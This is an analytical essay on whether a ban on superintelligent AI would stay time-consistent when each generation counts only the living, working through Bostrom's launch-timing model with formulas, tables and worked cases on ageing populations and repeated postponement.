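# Would each new generation keep a superintelligence ban? Verdicts that count only the living

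## The ban, the people who count and the meaning of time inconsistency

A ban on superintelligent AI could last for generations. Suppose a government adopts one because it is good on balance for the people alive at the time. The ban spares them the risk that superintelligence kills them, and they value this more than the medicine and wealth that superintelligence might have brought. Fifty years later, most people living under the ban will have been born after the decision, so the decision-makers did not count them. They can judge the ban by the same standard, what it does for the people then alive, but they may not reach the same verdict.

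A superintelligence ban is an enforced prohibition on building AI that far exceeds human ability, but it still allows narrower AI. No general ban of this kind was in force anywhere in December 2026.

*The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) described bills in the United States and the United Kingdom. Later the same month, *Sen. Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence, create Dept. of AI* (ABC News, 2026) reported on a bill that would, by its sponsors' summary, forbid any person or entity to develop or deploy such systems (Sanders and Casar, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*). In Britain, more than 70 MPs and peers asked the government to back Alex Sobel's proposed ban, and the government answered that a ban was not the right approach (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). The nearest thing to an enacted ban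 came from Bloomington, Indiana, where the city council voted 7–0 on 4 November to prohibit superintelligence within city limits. The mayor refused to sign on 19 November. According to Askins (2026), in *Bloomington mayor vetoes AI superintelligence ban, citing research, enforcement and surveillance concerns*, the council could try to override her on 2 December, but even then the ban would apply to only one city.

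### Who counts

Suppose a ban starts this year and a girl, Ruth, is born ten years into it. Moral views differ on whether her life counts in the decision to adopt the ban.

Presentism is the view that only people alive at the time of the decision count. (Metaphysicians use the same word for an unrelated view about the nature of time.) Ruth does not exist when the legislature votes, so a presentist gives no weight to anything that will happen to her, whether that is a good childhood under the ban or death at thirty in a launch that goes wrong. Once she is born, she counts as much as anyone else alive. A presentist who reviews the ban in its eleventh year therefore gives her full weight and gives none to the people who died during the first ten years.

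Necessitarianism counts only people who will exist whatever we choose. Thomas (2016), in *Topics in Population Ethics*, gives a simple version for a choice between two options, on which we prefer the option that gives more total welfare to the people who exist under both. So Ruth counts only if she would be born both with the ban and without it.

Actualism counts everyone who actually exists, now or in the future. If the legislature adopts the ban and Ruth is later born, she already counted on the day of the vote, though nobody could have known about her then. If it rejects the ban and she is never born, she never counts. This makes the view awkward to use, because who counts depends on the decision being made. Thomas gives an example in which creating a certain person would be wrong if we do not in fact create him, and obligatory if we do.

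Thomas treats these views as different ways to make one intuition precise, the intuition that there is no moral reason to create additional people with good lives (the principle of neutrality). They are all person-affecting views, meaning that an outcome matters only through its effects on particular people.

On an impersonal view, by contrast, the good lives of people who might come to exist add value. Ruth's life counts on the day of the vote. The life of any child who would have been born in her place counts just as much, and the only reason to prefer one child to the other is that one might have a better life. Extinction is then worse than the deaths of the living alone, because it also means the loss of Ruth and everyone who would have come after her.

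The two kinds of view can differ widely. Thomas imagines that the Earth will vaporise next year, killing everyone painlessly, unless everyone now alive endures suffering slightly worse for them than the prospect of a painless death. If they do, humanity will continue for a thousand generations. On one obvious reading of the principle of neutrality, the living should accept annihilation, whereas if more good lives mean more good, they should accept the suffering.

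For a superintelligence ban, though, necessitarianism and presentism count nearly the same people, because a ban changes who is conceived. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Nonidentity Problem*, a person's identity plausibly depends on the particular egg and sperm they came from, and a split-second delay would very probably mean that a different sperm fertilized the egg. Any large policy shifts the timing of conceptions across a society. The encyclopedia gives the example of climate policy. Strong action now would make the future better, but mostly for different people from those who would have lived in the worse one.

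A superintelligence ban would surely do at least as much to change who is born. People living under it would hold different jobs, move to different cities and meet different partners from people in a world where superintelligence had just arrived. Ruth, born ten years into the ban, would almost certainly not exist if someone had launched superintelligence at the start. If that launch had gone badly, there would be no children at all. So the people who exist both under the ban and under an immediate launch are very nearly the people already alive when the legislature votes. The same holds at any later vote. In year fifty, the people who will exist whichever way the vote goes are roughly those alive that year, so the group a necessitarian counts changes over time along with the group a presentist counts.

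There is an exception when the choice is between two end dates, such as ending the ban in year 30 or in year 40. If the two futures were identical up to year 30, Ruth would exist in both, and a necessitarian in year 0 would have to count her, while a presentist still would not. In practice, an announced end date would affect savings, careers and family plans from the first day, and even a slight change in behaviour can change who is conceived. The two views therefore differ only if the choice of plan affects nobody's behaviour for years.

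### The go/no-go comparison

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) worked out what a view centred on existing people implies about building superintelligence. He compares building it to having a dangerous operation for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient. The status quo is dangerous for everyone now alive, since about 170,000 people die every day and the rest will die within decades.

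Bostrom's simplest model allows only two options, launching superintelligence immediately or never launching it. Launch here means building and deploying superintelligence, treated as a single irreversible event. Bostrom grants that the real process might be gradual, with no identifiable moment of launch, but thinks the problem would still have the same structure. The launch risk, p, is the probability that launch kills everyone.

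Without superintelligence, he supposes, the average living person has 40 years left. With it they would have 1,400. Launch therefore offers a probability of 1 − p of getting 1,400 years and a probability of p of getting nothing, and it raises life expectancy when

(1 − p) × 1,400 > 40,

which works out as p < 97.1%. At a risk of 97% the average person can still expect 42 years, slightly more than under a permanent ban. At 98% the figure is 28 and the ban wins.

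Both inputs are rough. Bostrom gets the 40 years by subtracting the median age of the world's population (a little over 30) from global life expectancy at birth (about 73) and rounding. This probably understates the true figure a little, since people who have reached 30 have already survived infancy. The difference hardly matters, because using 45 years instead of 40 gives a cut-off of 96.8%.

The 1,400-year figure matters much more. In developed countries, a healthy person in their early twenties has a roughly 0.05% to 0.08% chance of dying in a given year. If rejuvenation medicine could hold everyone at 0.07% indefinitely, the average remaining life would be 1/0.0007, or about 1,400 years. Bostrom calls this conservative, because superintelligence might also reduce accidents, infections and suicides, and because he leaves out more exotic possibilities such as uploading minds to computers.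 The figure could also be too high, because the model assumes that any superintelligence that does not kill people will stop them from ageing, and will do so at once for everyone, including those already close to death.

The general formula shows how much rests on this. Let h₀ be the yearly death rate among people now alive, which the model holds constant at 1/40, and m₁ the yearly death rate after a successful launch, 1/1,400. Let q₀ and q₁ be the quality of a year of life before and after launch. A person facing a constant death rate of h₀ can expect 1/h₀ more years, so a permanent ban is worth q₀/h₀ and an immediate launch is worth (1 − p) × q₁/m₁. Launch comes out ahead when

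p < 1 − (q₀ × m₁) / (q₁ × h₀).

Bostrom calculates the cut-off for several cases, including one in which superintelligence adds only 20 years to life.

| Life expectancy after a successful launch | Quality of life after launch, compared with now | Launch is better for the living if the risk is below |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1,400 years | the same | 97.1% |
| 1,400 years | twice as good | 98.6% |
| 1,400 years | ten times as good | 99.7% |
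| 60 years | the same | 33.3% |
| 60 years | twice as good | 66.7% |
| 60 years | ten times as good | 93.3% |

The comparison also treats a year of life in the distant future as worth just as much as next year. Many people do not value their lives this way. As Bostrom says, few would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining lifespan and dying on the spot. Later in the paper he adds a discount rate, which gives less weight to later years. A discount of 3% a year adds 0.03 to both death rates in the formula and, for equal quality of life, lowers the cut-off from 97% to about 44%. This agrees with his published results, in which, if safety never improves, a 20% risk is worth taking immediately and a 50% risk is never worth taking. If life after launch is also twice as good, the cut-off rises to about 72%. The 97% figure is therefore quite sensitive to these assumptions, but under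 a wide range of them, a view that counts only the living still implies accepting risks that most people would find shocking.

It does not follow that anyone ought to run such a risk. Bostrom heads one of his tables "Acceptable AI-risk", but "acceptable" there means only that launch raises the quality-adjusted life expectancy of people alive today. He concludes that the analysis does not by itself support any particular policy. In a note at the top of the version he posted to an online forum, also called *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he adds that judging which timeline is best all things considered would require taking other important factors into account. He has left the impersonal assessment, which would include Ruth and her descendants, for later work.

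### Time inconsistency

A plan is time-inconsistent when it is best by some standard today but no longer best by the same standard later, even though nothing unexpected has happened.

A man on holiday decides at breakfast to go swimming at noon. He knows the water will be cold and thinks the swim is worth it. At noon he no longer wants to go in, although the water is exactly as cold as he expected. At both times he gives enormous weight to discomfort that is about to begin and very little to discomfort a few hours away. Economists call this hyperbolic discounting. Bostrom uses a similar swimmer to explain how people might put off launching superintelligence each time the appointed date arrived. He estimates that a constant discount rate would have to be around 50% per minute to produce the same behaviour.

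Presentism can lead to the same pattern in people who are not impatient. Suppose a couple are renovating their house and intend to have a child in two years. They could spend a weekend stripping the old lead paint from the spare room. If they leave it, the paint will harm the child who sleeps there. By a standard that counts only people now alive, the best plan is to save the weekend and leave the paint on for good. Two years later the child exists and counts, so by the same standard the plan is now a bad one. The couple have learned nothing new, since they meant to have a child from the start. Thomas objects to presentism on the general ground that a presentist sees nothing wrong in setting off a chain of events that will harm only someone who does not exist yet, but once that person exists we would regret it and want to undo it.

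A change of plan is not time-inconsistent if it responds to new information. If the swimmer reaches the beach and finds it full of jellyfish, he stays out for a reason that would have changed his mind at breakfast too, had he known. The same is true of a legislature that adopts a ban because it believes the launch risk is 99%, then repeals it when researchers show that the risk was only 1%.

Other plans are conditional from the beginning. Someone who plans to swim unless the red flag is up, and goes home because it is, has followed his plan. One of Bostrom's more elaborate models leads to a plan of this kind. The decision-makers start out not knowing how dangerous the system is; the risk could be any of seven values between 1% and 99%. Each time safety work has cut the risk by another fifth, they run a test, which the system fails with a probability equal to its remaining risk. Their best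 policy is to launch fairly soon if the system keeps passing and hold off if it keeps failing. Two generations that see different test results could therefore both follow this policy and do opposite things.

In a real ban all of these would be mixed together, since people would learn a great deal over fifty years. One way to separate them is to imagine telling the first decision-makers everything in advance. If the swimmer had heard about the jellyfish at breakfast, he would have changed his plan then. Telling him that the water would feel cold and that he would want to back out would have changed nothing, because he already expected the cold and still wanted his later self to get in. The couple also know that there will be a child, and as presentists they still leave the paint where it is. If two verdicts by the same standard would still conflict when the first decision-makers knew everything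 in advance, the conflict is time inconsistency.

The go/no-go comparison cannot produce a conflict of this kind. Its inputs are the years people have left without superintelligence, the years they would have with it, the quality of those years and the launch risk, so a change in the date or the people doesn't affect the verdict unless one of these inputs changes too. Suppose the launch risk stays at 90%. For the people of 2026, launch offers 140 expected years against 40 without it, so they favour it. If everyone has been replaced by someone else by 2076 and the average remaining life is still 40 years, the new population also compares 140 with 40 and favours launch. If the risk stays at 99% instead, both populations compare 14 with 40 and keep the ban.

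Safety research might lower the risk from 99% in 2026 to 90% in 2076, in which case the population of 2026 would reject an immediate launch and the population of 2076 would accept one. These verdicts concern different launches, at different dates and risks. The people of 2026 who expect to be alive in 2076 would also favour the later launch, because by then they will be old and have few years to lose.

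A real conflict requires a choice of date. To choose one, people have to weigh the extra safety from another year of waiting against the deaths during that year, and a presentist counts only the deaths of people who are alive when the choice is made. Those people will be largely different in 2076 than in 2026. Bostrom touches on something close to this in the same footnote as the swimmer. If the people with influence over deployment are always neither very old nor very sick, they may always prefer to wait a few decades, and by then a new cohort with its own reasons for delay may have replaced them, without anyone having changed their mind.

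## How a view that counts only the living picks the date to end a ban

Suppose the people living under a ban can end it whenever they like, and safety research makes launching a superintelligence a little less dangerous every year. For a presentist, the best date to end the ban is the one that gives the people now alive the most expected years of life. Bostrom derives a formula for that date in an appendix to his paper.

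### The timing formula

As in the go/no-go comparison, the yearly death rate is h₀ = 1/40 before launch (Bostrom's own symbol is m₀) and m₁ = 1/1,400 after a successful one. The launch risk starts at p₀ and shrinks by a fixed share g each year. In continuous time this makes it p₀e^(−rt) after t years, where r = −ln(1 − g), so a yearly reduction of 10% corresponds to an r of about 0.105. A person alive today can then expect

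E(t) = (1 − e^(−h₀t)) / h₀ + e^(−h₀t) × (1 − p₀e^(−rt)) / m₁

more years of life if launch happens t years from now.

The part before the plus sign is the time people live before launch. It is zero if launch is immediate and rises towards 40 years, the value of a permanent ban, the later launch happens. The rest is the time they live after launch. A person gets this time only if they survive until launch, which has probability e^(−h₀t), and the launch succeeds. They can then expect to live another 1/m₁, or 1,400, years.

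To find the best date, imagine that launch is possible today at a risk of p and people are considering a short delay. For each year of delay, safety work removes r × p of risk, which is worth r × p × 1,400 expected years. They also get to live through the year itself, whatever happens at launch. Against this, they have a chance of h₀ of dying during the delay and losing what launch offered them, (1 − p) × 1,400 years. The gains and losses balance when

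r × p + m₁ = h₀ × (1 − p),

and solving for p gives the launch threshold,

p* = (h₀ − m₁) / (h₀ + r).

Above this risk, waiting adds to the life expectancy of the living. Below it, waiting costs them more than it gains. The best wait is however long it takes for the risk to fall from p₀ to p*:

t* = (1/r) × ln(p₀/p*).

If the risk is already below the threshold, the best date is today.

The threshold depends on the speed of safety progress but not on the starting risk, which only affects how long people have to wait. When progress is slow, people should accept a higher risk, because another year of waiting lowers the risk so little. If there is no progress, r is zero and the threshold is 97%, the same cut-off as in the choice between launching now and never launching.

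### Two worked cases

Suppose the risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year. The threshold is 0.0243/0.1304, or 18.6%, and the risk takes 9.4 years to fall that far. The table shows how the people alive at the start would fare if the ban ended on other dates.

| Launch date | Launch risk by then | Share of the original population still alive | Expected remaining years, counted from the start |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
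| Now | 50% | 100% | 700 |
| Year 3 | 36% | 93% | 828 |
| Year 9.4 | 19% | 79% | 910 |
| Year 20 | 6% | 61% | 813 |
| Year 50 | 0.3% | 29% | 429 |
| Never | – | – | 40 |

By year 50, launch is almost perfectly safe, but 71% of the people who counted at the start have died without it. Their life expectancy would have been higher if they had launched on the first day at a 50% risk.

If the risk instead starts at 80% and falls by only 1% a year, the threshold rises to 69% and the wait is 14.3 years. Three in ten of the original population die during the wait, and the survivors then take a gamble they will probably lose. On these assumptions, this is still the best a presentist can do for the original population, though not by much. It gives them 313 expected years, against 280 for an immediate launch.

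Bostrom's published table of waiting times also lists 14.3 years as the best wait for a starting risk of 95% at the same rate of progress. A commenter on the forum version, who had coded the model independently, pointed out that this figure should be about 31.4 years. The formula gives the same result.

Very fast progress also leads to short waits. If the risk starts at 50% and halves every year, the threshold is only 3.4%, but the risk reaches it in 3.9 years. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by only 1% a year, it is already below the 69% threshold and people should launch at once. Waits are long when the rate of progress is between these two, or when the starting risk is extreme. With the error corrected, the longest wait in the table (apart from one case in which launch is never worthwhile) is 58 years, for a risk that starts at 99% and falls by 0.1% a year. So in its basic form, the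 model rarely supports a ban that outlasts most of the people who adopt it.

Another commenter objected that the figure of 1,400 years looked arbitrary, and that a million or a billion would have made immediate launch the best choice in all but extreme cases. Bostrom agreed that he had picked it somewhat arbitrarily. But the figure matters much less here than the commenter thought, because a longer life after a successful launch makes it more important both to live until launch and for the launch to succeed. If nobody ever died after a successful launch, the wait would shorten from 9.4 years to 9.1 in the 50% example, and from 14.3 to 11.4 in the 80% example.

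### Running the calculation again three years later

Suppose the people alive three years into the 9.4-year wait redo the calculation for themselves. The risk has fallen from 50% to 36%. The threshold is still 18.6%, and the risk will take another 6.4 years to reach it, so they arrive at the same date.

The commenter who found the error in the table worried that the delay would never end. If the average person always has 40 years left, the commenter reasoned, a calculation that gives a three-year delay today would give another three-year delay next year, and so on forever. That would be true if the launch risk stayed the same. But the calculation depends on both the death rate of the living and the launch risk, and next year the death rate is the same while the risk is lower.

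The fixed death rate keeps the chosen date from changing because it makes people discount the future exponentially. A year of life ten years from now is worth less to someone today than a year of life now, since they may not be alive for it. With a constant death rate, the chance of being alive shrinks by the same proportion each additional year. In *The Paradox of Doom*, Growiec and Prettner (2025) derive this result from the economist Olivier Blanchard's "perpetual youth" model, in which people never become more likely to die as they age. In their version, people who care only about their own consumption discount the future at a rate equal to their chance of dying, including from human extinction.

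In *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization* (1956), the economist Robert Strotz studied people who make a plan and are free to revise it later. He showed that if the weight they give to a future moment depends only on how far away it is, they will in general stick to their plans only if that weight declines exponentially, a pattern called exponential discounting.

In the 50% example, someone judging at the start has a 79% chance of living to a launch in year 9.4 and a 73% chance of living to one in year 12.4, so postponing launch from the earlier date to the later one cuts their chance of seeing it by about 7%. Someone judging in year 3 has higher chances, 85% and 79%, but the postponement still cuts their chance of seeing launch by about 7%. It also adds the same amount of safety as before, so the answer to whether to postpone is the same in year 3 as it was at the start.

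By year 3 there are also toddlers, who had no weight in the original decision, but in this model they don't change the best launch date. A two-year-old and an eighty-year-old both have a 2.5% chance of dying within the year and an average of 40 years left, so both would pick the same date. When a presentist adds the children to the calculation and removes the dead, this can change only the number of people, which multiplies the value of every date by the same amount.

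So replacing the people who count changes the date only if the newcomers have different prospects from the people they replace. Bostrom rules this out by assuming a constant death rate.

### What discounting and a better life do to the date

Bostrom also applies his discount rate, ρ, to the timing model, on top of the chance of dying first. This changes the threshold to

p* = (h₀ − m₁) / (h₀ + ρ + r).

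Discounting future years lowers the threshold for acceptable risk, so people should wait longer. At a discount rate of 3% a year, the 1,400 years after a successful launch are worth about 33 years now, and the 40 years under a permanent ban are worth about 18. A successful launch then not quite doubles a person's prospects instead of multiplying them by 35, which makes a high risk of immediate death much harder to justify.

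He then makes other changes on top of the discount rate. The table gives the best wait in each version, with the launch risk at that date in brackets.

| Version of the model | Risk starts at 50% and falls 10% a year | Risk starts at 80% and falls 1% a year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Basic | 9.4 years (19%) | 14.3 years (69%) |
| 3% discount rate | 11.3 years (15%) | 75.8 years (37%) |
| 3% discount rate, life twice as good after launch | 6.7 years (25%) | 27.1 years (61%) |
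| 3% discount rate, life ten times as good after launch | 4.1 years (32%) | 2.6 months (80%) |
| 3% discount rate, life twice as good, diminishing value of extra years | 8.4 years (21%) | 31.7 years (58%) |

The date moves by only a few years either way if safety progress is reasonably fast, but it can fall almost anywhere between this year and the end of the century if progress is slow.

The wait of 75.8 years is a weak argument for a ban lasting generations. Only 15% of the people who chose the date would live to see it in the model, which ignores aging, and hardly any would in reality. They also have almost nothing at stake in the choice, since ending the ban in year 76 rather than never is worth less than two weeks of discounted life to each of them. Another of Bostrom's results with the same discount rate is a wait of 825 years, by which time the model's death rate would leave about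 nine of today's eight billion people alive. For a presentist, dates like these are hardly different from "never", though the exact year would matter much more to the people alive when it came.

A better life after launch brings the date forward, since people lose more by missing it. But however good that life is, people have to survive the launch to enjoy it, so the threshold can't rise above (h₀ + ρ)/(h₀ + ρ + r). With a starting risk of 50%, progress of 10% a year and a 3% discount rate, the wait never drops below about 3.6 years.

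A better life after launch can also reverse the effect of discounting. Impatient people care little about distant centuries, so they wait longer if launch only adds years to their lives, but they want to launch sooner if it also makes those years much better. Bostrom attributes the reversal to the size of the improvement, but his results show that the rate of safety progress matters too. If life becomes twice as good, raising the discount rate from 1.5% to 5% shortens the wait from 7.7 years to 5.7 when the starting risk is 50% and safety progress is 10% a year. The same increase lengthens the wait from 21.9 years to 31.4 when the starting risk is 80% and progress is 1% a year.

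### When extra years are worth less and less

The versions above assume that doubling the length of a life doubles its value. The last row of the table drops this assumption. Following estimates from health economics, Bostrom supposes that the value of a life rises with the 0.74th power of its length in discounted, quality-adjusted years, so doubling the length multiplies the value by only about 1.67. This makes people more cautious about risking the years they already expect to have. It delays the date modestly, from 6.7 years to 8.4, or from 27.1 to 31.7.

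One side effect is that the launch date no longer stays fixed. People facing a 50% risk that falls by 10% a year plan to launch after 8.4 years, when the risk will be 20.6%. But Bostrom also finds that people who start with a 20% risk should wait 1.1 years. So when the first group reaches its launch date and repeats the calculation with 20.6% as the starting risk, it will find that it should wait about 15 months longer. Repeating the calculation after that delay adds about six more months.

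A failed launch looks worse on launch day than it did on the first day, even though nobody has aged or learned anything in the meantime. Seen from the first day, a launch that fails in year 8.4 still leaves people with eight years of life, including the first few, which they value most. By launch day, the same failure leaves them with nothing, because the calculation counts only years still to come. Exponential discounting guarantees a stable date when the value of a life is the sum of the values of its separate years, but this version doesn't value lives that way. The inconsistency is small and comes from people's attitude to risk, so it would arise even in a population with no births.

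### A short pause at the end

Safety research probably won't progress at a constant rate. Before superintelligence exists, researchers must work with weaker systems and guess what will carry over. Once it exists, they can test it, modify it and perhaps use it in the research. Bostrom therefore divides the wait into a period before the system is ready and a deliberate pause between building it and deploying it.

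During the pause, he supposes, progress is very fast at first and then slows down. In one scenario, the risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for 0.3 years, 25% a year for the next year, 5% a year for five more years and 2% a year after that. If the system is ready today, these are the best pauses:

| Launch risk when the system is ready | Best pause before deployment |
| --- | --- |
| 1% | None |
| 5% | 3.6 months |
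| 20% or 50% | 1.3 years |
| 80%, 95% or 99% | 6.3 years |

Every pause in the table ends when progress slows down, because slower progress raises the threshold that the risk must fall below before launch. Under the basic formula, the threshold is only 2% while the risk is falling at 70% a year, since waiting reduces the risk so quickly. The threshold is 8% at 25% a year, 32% at 5% and 54% at 2%. A system that started at 50% has a risk of 26% after 1.3 years. That was far too high the day before, when the threshold was 8%, but it is low enough once the threshold jumps to 32%. Bostrom's own calculation for this scenario includes discounting, a better life after launch and diminishing value, but the basic formula matches his pause for each of the seven starting risks without them.

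The pause is so useful that it can be worth hurrying to reach it, an approach Bostrom sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In the scenario above, the first 1.3 years with the real system cut the risk by almost half, which would take nearly 13 years at 5% a year. Suppose the system would normally take ten years to build, the risk starts at 50% and falls by 5% a year until the system is built, and people could build it as fast as they liked. In that case, Bostrom finds that they should build it immediately, pause for 1.3 years and launch 8.7 years ahead of schedule.

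A superintelligence ban that forbids building as well as deployment keeps researchers in the slow period for as long as it lasts. If Bostrom is right about the burst of progress, the living would do better to lift the ban on building first and keep the ban on deployment for another year or so. But he chose the rates of progress to illustrate the idea and did not estimate them from data. The plan also works only if people can build the system and study it for a year without losing control of it, and the model leaves out any danger during the pause.

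## Why the date slips as people are born and die

With a constant death rate the date stays fixed, but only because the model gives a two-year-old and an eighty-year-old the same expected years left. A simple way to include ageing is to suppose that everyone lives exactly 80 years and that there are equal numbers of people at every age. A birth replaces each death, so the population's size and mix of ages never change. The average person still has 40 years left, as in Bostrom's model, but a newborn now has 80 and a 79-year-old has one.

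Births and deaths are enough to make the date slip. The people who adopt a ban pick the end date that is best for those alive at the time. When that date arrives, the people alive then apply the same standard and pick a later one, even though they have learned nothing new. In some cases this repeats forever.

### A threshold that rises with age

In the first year of the ban, one in 80 of the people now alive will die. After u years, everyone who was older than 80 − u at the start is dead, and the survivors are losing one year-group out of the 80 − u that remain. Their yearly death rate is therefore

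h(u) = 1/(80 − u).

This is 1 in 80 at the start, 1 in 55 after 25 years, 1 in 40 after 40 years and 1 in 10 after 70.

The trade-off in delaying launch by a year is the same as before, but the chance of dying during that year is now h(u) instead of a constant 1 in 40. The launch threshold becomes

p*(u) = (h(u) − m₁) / (h(u) + r).

If the launch risk falls by 1% a year, the threshold for people now alive depends on how far away the launch is. It is 52% for a launch today, 62% for one in 25 years and 69% for one in 40 years. The threshold rises because they expect to be old by then, and old people have little time left to wait for a safer launch.

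The population as a whole does not get older, though, because children keep joining it. One in 80 people dies every year (h₀ = 1/80), so the people alive in any given year have a threshold of 52% for launching that year. Today's people plan to accept a risk of 62% in year 25. But by then nearly a third of the population will have been born since the start. These people will all be under 25 and in no hurry, so the threshold for the population as a whole will still be 52%.

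Bostrom points out that the young and old people alive at any one time have conflicting interests in the timing of launch, since the young can tolerate longer delays. In an ageing population, the same conflict also arises between people living at different dates, because the young people of year 25 had no say in the original plan.

### From year 25 to year 42

If the launch risk starts at 80% and falls by 1% a year, the first population does best to launch in year 25.3. With a constant death rate, the best wait was only 14.3 years. The average remaining life is 40 years in both models, but half as many people die in the first year in the ageing population. Suppose that each time the planned launch date arrives, the people then alive recalculate the best date for themselves.

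| Year of the decision | Launch date chosen | Launch risk on that date | Expected years for the first population if launch happens then |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | Year 25.3 | 62% | 385 |
| 25.3 | Year 35.7 | 56% | 370 |
| 35.7 | Year 39.8 | 54% | 356 |
| 39.8 | Year 41.4 | 53% | 350 |
| Eventually | Year 42.4 | 52% | 346 |

The postponements shrink from ten years to four, then to a year and a half, then to a few months. They end in year 42.4, when the risk has fallen to 52% and the people then alive gain nothing by waiting longer. More frequent reviews would lead to the same final date in smaller steps. By year 10, for example, the best date has already moved to year 29.5, so ten years of waiting have brought launch only about six years closer.

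To show who causes the first postponement, the table divides the people alive in year 25.3 into those already alive when the ban began and those born since. It gives the expected remaining years for each group.

| | Launch on schedule | Postpone to year 35.7 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Alive when the ban began (68% of the population) | 532 | 510 |
| Born since (32%) | 532 | 628 |
| Everyone | 532 | 547 |

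The older group, taken together, still wants to launch on schedule, so without any births the date would not have changed. But the younger group loses nobody during another ten years of waiting and gets a safer launch, and its gain outweighs the older group's loss.

The people who chose the original date had considered the same postponement and rejected it. For the average person alive in year 0, moving launch from year 25.3 to year 35.7 cuts the chance of living to see it from 68% to 55%, a relative reduction of 19%. For the average person alive in year 25.3, it cuts the chance from 100% to 87%, a reduction of 13%. The gain in safety is the same in both cases. If the death rate were constant, the two reductions would also be the same, and both groups would reach the same verdict.

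For the first population, the slippage lowers the average from 385 expected years to 346, still well above the 280 they would have had from launching on the first day. But people younger than about 38 when the ban began gain from the delay, because they live to see launch either way and face a risk of 52% instead of 62%. People between about 38 and 55, a fifth of the population, each lose more than 500 expected years, because they would have lived to the planned launch but die before the actual one.

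The date slips much less when safety research moves quickly. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, the first plan is to launch in year 13.6, and the actual launch comes in year 15.3. The first population loses less than three years out of 1,036 as a result. The extra delay is short because the risk soon falls far enough to satisfy even a population full of children.

All these figures assume that each population expects its own date to hold. People who saw the next postponement coming might choose differently.

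### The same problem in the economics of saving

Economists have studied a closely related problem, in which a government decides how much a country should save. In 1988, Calvo and Obstfeld showed in *Optimal Time-Consistent Fiscal Policy with Finite Lifetimes* that when people have finite lives, some ways of adding up a society's welfare lead to time-inconsistent plans, for the reasons Strotz had given.

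Gonzalez, Lazkano and Smulders (2015) describe a version that closely resembles the ban. A new generation is born every period and lives for two, so one young and one old generation are always alive. Each government maximises a weighted sum of the welfare of those two generations. Today's government gives no weight to the generation that will be born next period, but next period's government does. By the standards of today's government, its successor will therefore save too much and transfer too little to the old. Gonzalez, Lazkano and Smulders call this a future bias. Under the ban, the equivalent of saving too much is waiting too long. The first population wants a launch in year 25 for the sake of its own members, who will be old by then, but its successors wait for a safer launch that many of those members will not live to see.

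Future bias is the reverse of the swimmer's problem. The swimmer is very impatient about the next few minutes and patient about everything after that. The first population under the ban is patient about the early years, when only one in 80 of its members dies each year, and less patient about later ones. It expects to be in a hurry by year 25, but when that year comes, the population is as patient as it was at the start.

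A government can also become inconsistent in a population where nobody ages. Ekeland and Lazrak (2008), in *Equilibrium policies when preferences are time inconsistent*, used Blanchard's perpetual youth model. The government in their model counts the unborn, but it discounts each unborn person's welfare back to that person's birth and living people's welfare back to the present. The weight it gives to consumption s years from now is the sum of one part for people already alive and another for people not yet born, and the relative size of the two parts changes with s. As a result, its preferences between two future dates can change merely because time has passed.

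In their formula, the part for the living is proportional to e^(−(δ+π)s), where π is the death rate and δ is the rate at which individuals discount their own future. This is ordinary exponential discounting, so a government that left the unborn out of the sum would be consistent. This matches the result for the ban under a constant death rate. Counting only the living therefore doesn't make the date slip by itself. The living must also have a death rate that rises as they age, while births keep the whole population's death rate constant.

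### A launch that never comes

In the cases so far, the ban ends because safety research eventually lowers the risk to a level that the people alive will accept. Suppose instead that research has stalled with the risk at 30%, and that a successful launch is worth much less than 1,400 years because it rejuvenates everyone only once. Each person can then expect 80 more years, as many as a newborn can without a launch.

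Launching today then gives the average person 0.7 × 80 = 56 years, while a permanent ban gives 40. The best plan is to launch in 24 years, which gives 59.6.

Waiting can be worthwhile even when the risk is not falling. People who wait a year get to live that year before facing the risk, and those still alive at launch can gain the same 80 years as before. But one in 80 of them dies during the year and misses a launch worth 56 years. That is an average loss of 0.7 years per person, which is less than the year they gain. The loss rises as the group gets older. After 24 years, one in 56 is dying each year, so the average loss reaches a full year and waiting no longer helps.

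In year 24, however, the population is no older than it was at the start. One in 80 people still dies each year, the risk is still 30%, and the best plan is again to launch in 24 years. The people of year 48 and every later population reach the same conclusion. Each population expects its plan to give its members an average of 59.6 more years of life, but they get 40, which is fewer than if they had launched immediately.

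Making launch safer doesn't help in this case. If the risk were fixed at 0.1%, launching immediately would give the average person 79.9 years, almost twice as many as a permanent ban. The best plan would still be to wait 29 days, which adds about 21 minutes to the average life expectancy. A population that strictly followed its standard would wait, the population alive 29 days later would do the same, and launch would never happen. In practice, people would surely notice the pattern after the first few postponements, but the example shows how small the gain from each postponement can be compared with the eventual loss.

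The result also doesn't depend on resetting everyone to 80 years. In one of Bostrom's less generous cases, launch adds only 20 years to the average remaining life. Suppose each living person gains exactly 20 years and the risk again stays at 30%. Launching today then gives an average of 42 more years of life, and a permanent ban gives 40. The best plan is to launch in 33 years, which gives an average of 44.1. As before, every population plans to wait that long, so the launch never happens.

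### When the ban has to end

Whether the ban ends depends on how much launch is worth to the people alive. At a risk of p it offers them (1 − p)/m₁ expected years. If they wait a year they gain that year, and a share h₀ of them die and lose what launch offered. Even with no safety progress, a short wait therefore pays whenever

(1 − p)/m₁ < 1/h₀.

In the 80-year population, 1/h₀ is 80 years, which is also the life expectancy of a newborn. If launch is always worth less than 80 years, the people alive will always prefer to wait a little longer and the ban will never end.

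If launch is worth more than 80 years from the start and never becomes more dangerous, the ban must end. Suppose the people alive on some date postpone launch by u years, during which the risk falls from p to p′. Each of them lives for at most u years during the wait, and a share h₀u of them die before it is over. So the postponement gives them less than

u + (1 − h₀u) × (1 − p′)/m₁

expected years on average. They will choose it only if it beats an immediate launch, which gives (1 − p)/m₁. Rearranging, this requires

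p − p′ > u × [h₀(1 − p′) − m₁].

The risk never rises above its starting value p₀, so each year of postponement has to remove more than h₀(1 − p₀) − m₁ of risk. This is a positive number when launch is worth more than 80 years at the start. But the total risk available to remove is only p₀. If T is the total length of the ban, over all its postponements, then

T < p₀ / [h₀(1 − p₀) − m₁].

The proof doesn't assume that safety research proceeds at a steady rate. It covers a long stall followed by a breakthrough, for instance, as long as the risk never goes up.

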